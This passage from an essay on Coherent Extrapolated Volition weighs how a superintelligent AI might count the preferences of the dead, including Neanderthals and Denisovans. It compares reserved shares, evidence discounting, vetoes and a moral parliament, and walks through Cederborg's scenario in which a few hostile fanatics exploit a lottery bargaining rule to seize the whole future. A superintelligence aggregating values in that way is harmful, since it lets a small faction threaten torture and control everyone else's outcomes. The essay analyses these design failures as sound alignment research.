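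This case is plausible because Neanderthals lived in small groups that were often isolated from one another, and no obvious amount of isolation turns one lineage into two. New discoveries would have the same effect. Until 2010, nobody knew that Denisovans had existed. A list with only living humans and Neanderthals would have given the living half of the influence, and ending ageing would have passed with 55%. Adding Denisovans, who were identified from a finger bone found in a Siberian cave, would have removed that majority.

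A similar problem arises when people must decide what to do while unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) discusses the rule of following whichever theory one finds most likely. Under this rule, someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in egoism should be a utilitarian. But if she divides the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%, and she should be an egoist instead. Splitting utilitarianism into versions reduces its influence, whereas splitting Neanderthals into more groups increases theirs, but both results depend on how the theories or groups are labeled.

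The builders could avoid this by making the two Neanderthal groups split a single Neanderthal share. But they would then have to decide which divisions are basic enough to earn a full share, which is the original problem. Individuals would also differ enormously in weight. If each lineage got a third of the influence, a Neanderthal would have about 28 times the weight of a living person, using the rough headcount above. A member of the Zlatý kůň woman's people might have the weight of several million living people if that group got its own share. The Roman also has no obvious place on the list. If he belongs with living humans, so do most of the other dead, and the living would have to divide their third with them.

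### Reserving a share

The builders could instead fix *s* directly. If *s* is 10%, each dead person gets 0.1/*D* and each living person gets 0.9/*L*, where *D* and *L* are the numbers of dead and living. Support for ending ageing is then 67%. New fossils or new estimates of the number of dead would not change the dead's combined weight. A fixed share also limits the harm if the AI has misunderstood the dead. Even if all the dead opposed a policy, it would pass with the support of 56% of the living.

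Strength of preference would rarely overturn a result like this. The dead would have to care more than 18 times as much as the living to defeat the policy. If both groups care equally, a 10% share for the dead matters mainly when the living are almost evenly divided. If 40% of the dead are in favour, for example, their share changes the result only when between 50% and about 51% of the living are in favour.

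No argument for including the dead supports giving them 10% rather than 1% or 30%. Whoever picks the number is likely to pick one that suits them, and that number may last a long time. New Zealand's Parliament created four Māori seats in 1867, when a share proportional to population would have been more than a dozen, and there were still four in the early 1990s.

The share also has to be divided among the dead. Dividing it equally per individual gives the Neanderthals about 0.25% of the 10%, or 0.025% of the total. Dividing it equally per lineage makes the result depend again on what counts as a lineage, but counting one lineage as several no longer reduces the share of the living.

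A worse problem arises if the AI keeps its list of living and dead up to date. With the figures above, a person's weight falls by a factor of about 120 when they die, so a faction that killed its rivals would reduce their influence almost as much as if the base included only the living. Fixing each group's membership at a past date would solve most of this problem.

### Discounting for guesswork

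A less arbitrary way to shrink the influence of the dead is to weight each volition by how well the AI knows it. Let *r* be the proportion of a person's extrapolated volition that comes from evidence about that person or their people. Each person's weight is their *r* divided by the sum of everyone's *r*. This fits Yudkowsky's original scheme, where a volition with a lot of spread adds less to coherence.

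Suppose *r* is 1 for the living and averages 5% for the dead. The dead then have 40% of the influence, and support for ending ageing is 58%. If the average is 1%, support is between 66% and 67%, almost the same as with a reserved share of 10%. The policy loses its majority once the average passes 15%. The dead would therefore gain influence as historians and archaeologists learned more about them, which seems right.

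But the rule would give most of the dead's influence to those who left the most evidence. A Roman senator might have 50 times the weight of the childless Roman, and an even greater advantage over a Neanderthal. Conquerors who burned a people's books would have permanently reduced that people's influence. If the reason for including the farmer was to give back some of what a conqueror took from him, this is the wrong rule. The rule could also give infants a twentieth of an adult's share, because their views are mostly guesswork, and hardly anyone who wants infants in the base would accept that. The builders could exempt the living, but then they would be favouring them for being alive and not for being easier to understand.

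Discounting the dead may also count the same uncertainty twice. If the AI has no idea what a dead woman would think about ageing, it should put the chance that she would be in favour at about 50%. Thousands of people like her would add equally to both sides, so the living would decide the matter even if all the dead had full weight. In the example, with 70% of the living and 50% of the dead in favour, the policy passes with 51% when everyone counts equally. So even without a discount, the AI's ignorance does little damage as long as its estimates reflect it.

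An AI could also be confidently wrong. It might mistake colonial officials' opinions for those of the people they ruled, and report that 90% of that people opposed something. Giving this estimate less weight would help if the AI knew its evidence was bad, but then it could probably also correct the estimate.

### Letting the dead say no

The dead could also have the power to block policies but not to propose them. The AI would adopt a policy only if more than half of the living favoured it and less than some fraction *b* of the dead opposed it. In the example, 70% of the living favour ending ageing and 60% of the dead oppose it, so the dead would block it if *b* were a half but not if *b* were three quarters.

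One reason for this rule is Yudkowsky's view that distance and spread should weaken "do this" faster than "don't". The AI might be fairly sure that a Neanderthal would object to something dreadful but have no idea what she would want instead. A block could also protect the few wishes of the dead that can still be honored, such as wishes about graves, without letting the dead design later people's lives. Arbital's final check by the project's contributors is the same kind of block.

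However, blocking a change is harmless only if going without it is harmless. If ending ageing is possible and the dead block it, tens of millions of people will go on dying every year, and the dead will suffer none of the harm. They might also have thought of death from old age as natural or holy because they could do nothing about it. Extrapolation is supposed to correct opinions like this, but the living would be relying on the AI to do this well.

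Letting the dead block plans can easily let them choose the plan, since they can reject every one until they get one they like. Arbital proposes deleting the voters' strategic thoughts, which may work on extrapolated voters, though real legislators would never agree to it.

Giving many groups separate vetoes would make it hard to do anything. If each lineage independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a plan, the plan has an 86% chance of passing with three lineages but only 36% with twenty. Poland's parliament had a much more extreme version, in which any member could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and this wrecked one session after another in the eighteenth century. A single veto for all the dead, which required a large majority and covered only irreversible acts or their own remains, would avoid the worst of this. But it would give the Neanderthals almost no say in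 how the dead used it, unless votes were weighted by lineage.

### A parliament of volitions

None of these vote counts shows how a group might give way on one question to win on another. Arbital suggests handling this with Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament. The vegans' delegates could use most of their influence to protect animals, and they could win without taking over CEV because few people would get much out of hurting animals once a superintelligence was supplying everything they needed.

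Bostrom invented the parliament for a single person torn between moral theories. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 think only human welfare matters and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, and want linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals and want lentil curry. The last 20 object only to pork. Kira eats the pie if she follows her largest party, and the clams if she picks the dish that the most delegates think permissible. After bargaining, she probably eats the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it.

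A rule called proportional chances voting makes the large parties bargain. The delegates believe that the parliament will pick a winner by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. If ten delegates vote for something the other ninety hate, the ninety expect it to happen one time in ten, so they have a reason to offer those ten a compromise. After the bargaining, the parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes. The delegates never learn this, which is easy to arrange because they are imaginary.

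In a parliament of the living and the dead, many of the dead might care more about their graves, their gods or how people remember them than about whether future people grow old. The living could promise to look after the graves in return for votes on ageing. If everyone had equal weight, only about one in twelve of the dead would have to change sides for the policy to pass. Bargaining therefore makes strength of preference count without the AI having to measure it on a common scale.

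The parliament does not always produce a stable answer. Suppose living humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans each have a third of the delegates and must choose between plans A, B and C. The living rank them A, B, C, the Neanderthals B, C, A, and the Denisovans C, A, B. Two groups out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. Newberry and Ord say that the problem shrinks as the parliament bundles more decisions together and disappears if it settles everything at once. That single decision would be impossibly complicated for a person, but a superintelligence might manage it.

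### Whether more voters mean more blackmail

The lottery also gives power to people who want to hurt others, like the 1% who would create Hell for everyone else. In Cederborg's example, from *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a tiny number of fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment possible. Because the other delegates expect a lottery, they agree to a lesser punishment for everyone they represent. That punishment can still be horrific, as long as the AI can devise a much worse one.

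A reader of Cederborg's post suggested a milder case with some cake and five people, one of whom is a sadist who wants to spank the others. If bargaining fails, there is a four in five chance of cake and a one in five chance of a spanking. If being spanked is more than four times as bad as cake is good, the other four would give something up to avoid the lottery.

More generally, suppose a fraction *f* of the delegates are hostile, and everyone else values the best outcome at 1 and the worst the hostile delegates can do at −*h*. The lottery is then worth (1 − *f*) − *f* × *h* to everyone else. This is negative once *f* exceeds 1/(1 + *h*), and the hostile delegates can then demand everything. When *h* is 100, as in the Hell example, the threshold is just under 1%.

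The danger in this formula depends on the proportion of hostile people, so a larger base is no more dangerous if the dead are as decent as the living. But suppose 0.1% of the living and 1.5% of the dead are hostile even after extrapolation. With only the living in the base, the hostile fraction is well below the threshold. With everyone included and weighted equally, it is 1.4%, and the fanatics can take the whole future. If the dead have only a reserved 10%, it is 0.24%, and the threat fails. These numbers are invented, but writers in the past looked forward to the torment of unbelievers more often than writers do now, so it is plausible that a larger fraction of the dead would be hostile.

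Poor knowledge of the dead makes this problem worse. If the AI can't rule out a 1% chance that a given Roman is hostile, the other delegates must account for that chance as if the AI knew that one Roman in a hundred was hostile. An AI that had learned about a vanished people from that people's enemies might even invent fanatics who never existed.

Including only living people would not remove this risk. Cederborg puts no limit on how bad the punishment could be. If a superintelligence could devise one a billion times as bad as the best outcome is good, nine hostile people among the 8.2 billion now alive would be enough, and it would be very optimistic to assume there are fewer than nine. So the builders need a better bargaining rule whether or not they include the dead.

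Dropping the lottery would not be enough. Cederborg warns that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, and with equal weight per head the dead would easily form a majority. Alternatively, each side could get its own share of the resources if the talks fail. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a split of this kind as an intuitively attractive way to divide charitable donations among the causes that different moral theories recommend. But it works for charities because none of them is trying to ruin the others. In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, a hostile group can do 100 times as much harm with a given resource as anyone else can do good, so 1% of the resources would still be enough for blackmail.

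The builders would also have to stop anyone from using a share against other people. Cederborg's safeguard for preferences about other people would prevent much of this. It would also need to cover minds that the AI creates, because in his example the fanatics hurt each heretic by torturing new minds that the heretic has been made to care about. If a rule like this works, including the dead adds little risk of blackmail.

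### Checking a proposed weighting

One could judge a weighting by whether relabeling the lineages changes it, whether the dead could outvote the living on the living's survival, and whether people can revise it later. The table assumes that changing the rule takes two thirds of the influence and the living all vote together.

| Rule | Does relabelling lineages change it? | Could the dead outvote the living on survival? | Could the living revise it alone? |
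|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | No | Yes, by 93% to 7% | No |
| Equal weight per lineage | Yes | Yes, with two extinct lineages or more | No |
| Reserved share of 10% | No, unless the dead divide their share by lineage | No | Yes |
| Weight by evidence | No, if the AI rates each person separately | Yes, if *r* averages more than about 7.5% for the dead | Only if that average is under about 3.7% |
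| Power to block | No, if all the dead share one block | No, but they could block a rescue | Only if the block does not cover changes to the rule |

The survival check matters because nothing comparable is at stake for the dead. Any of the rules could pass it if the builders required the consent of the living for anything that threatens their lives and let no one block a rescue. The dead would keep their influence over everything else.

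Yudkowsky warned that extra rules are often easier to add to a starting procedure than to remove. Similarly, a share for the dead is easier to raise later than to lower. If the dead start with 10%, the living can raise that to 30% whenever they decide it was too small. If the dead start with half, the living can lower it only with the help of some of the dead, who would be voting to give up their own influence.
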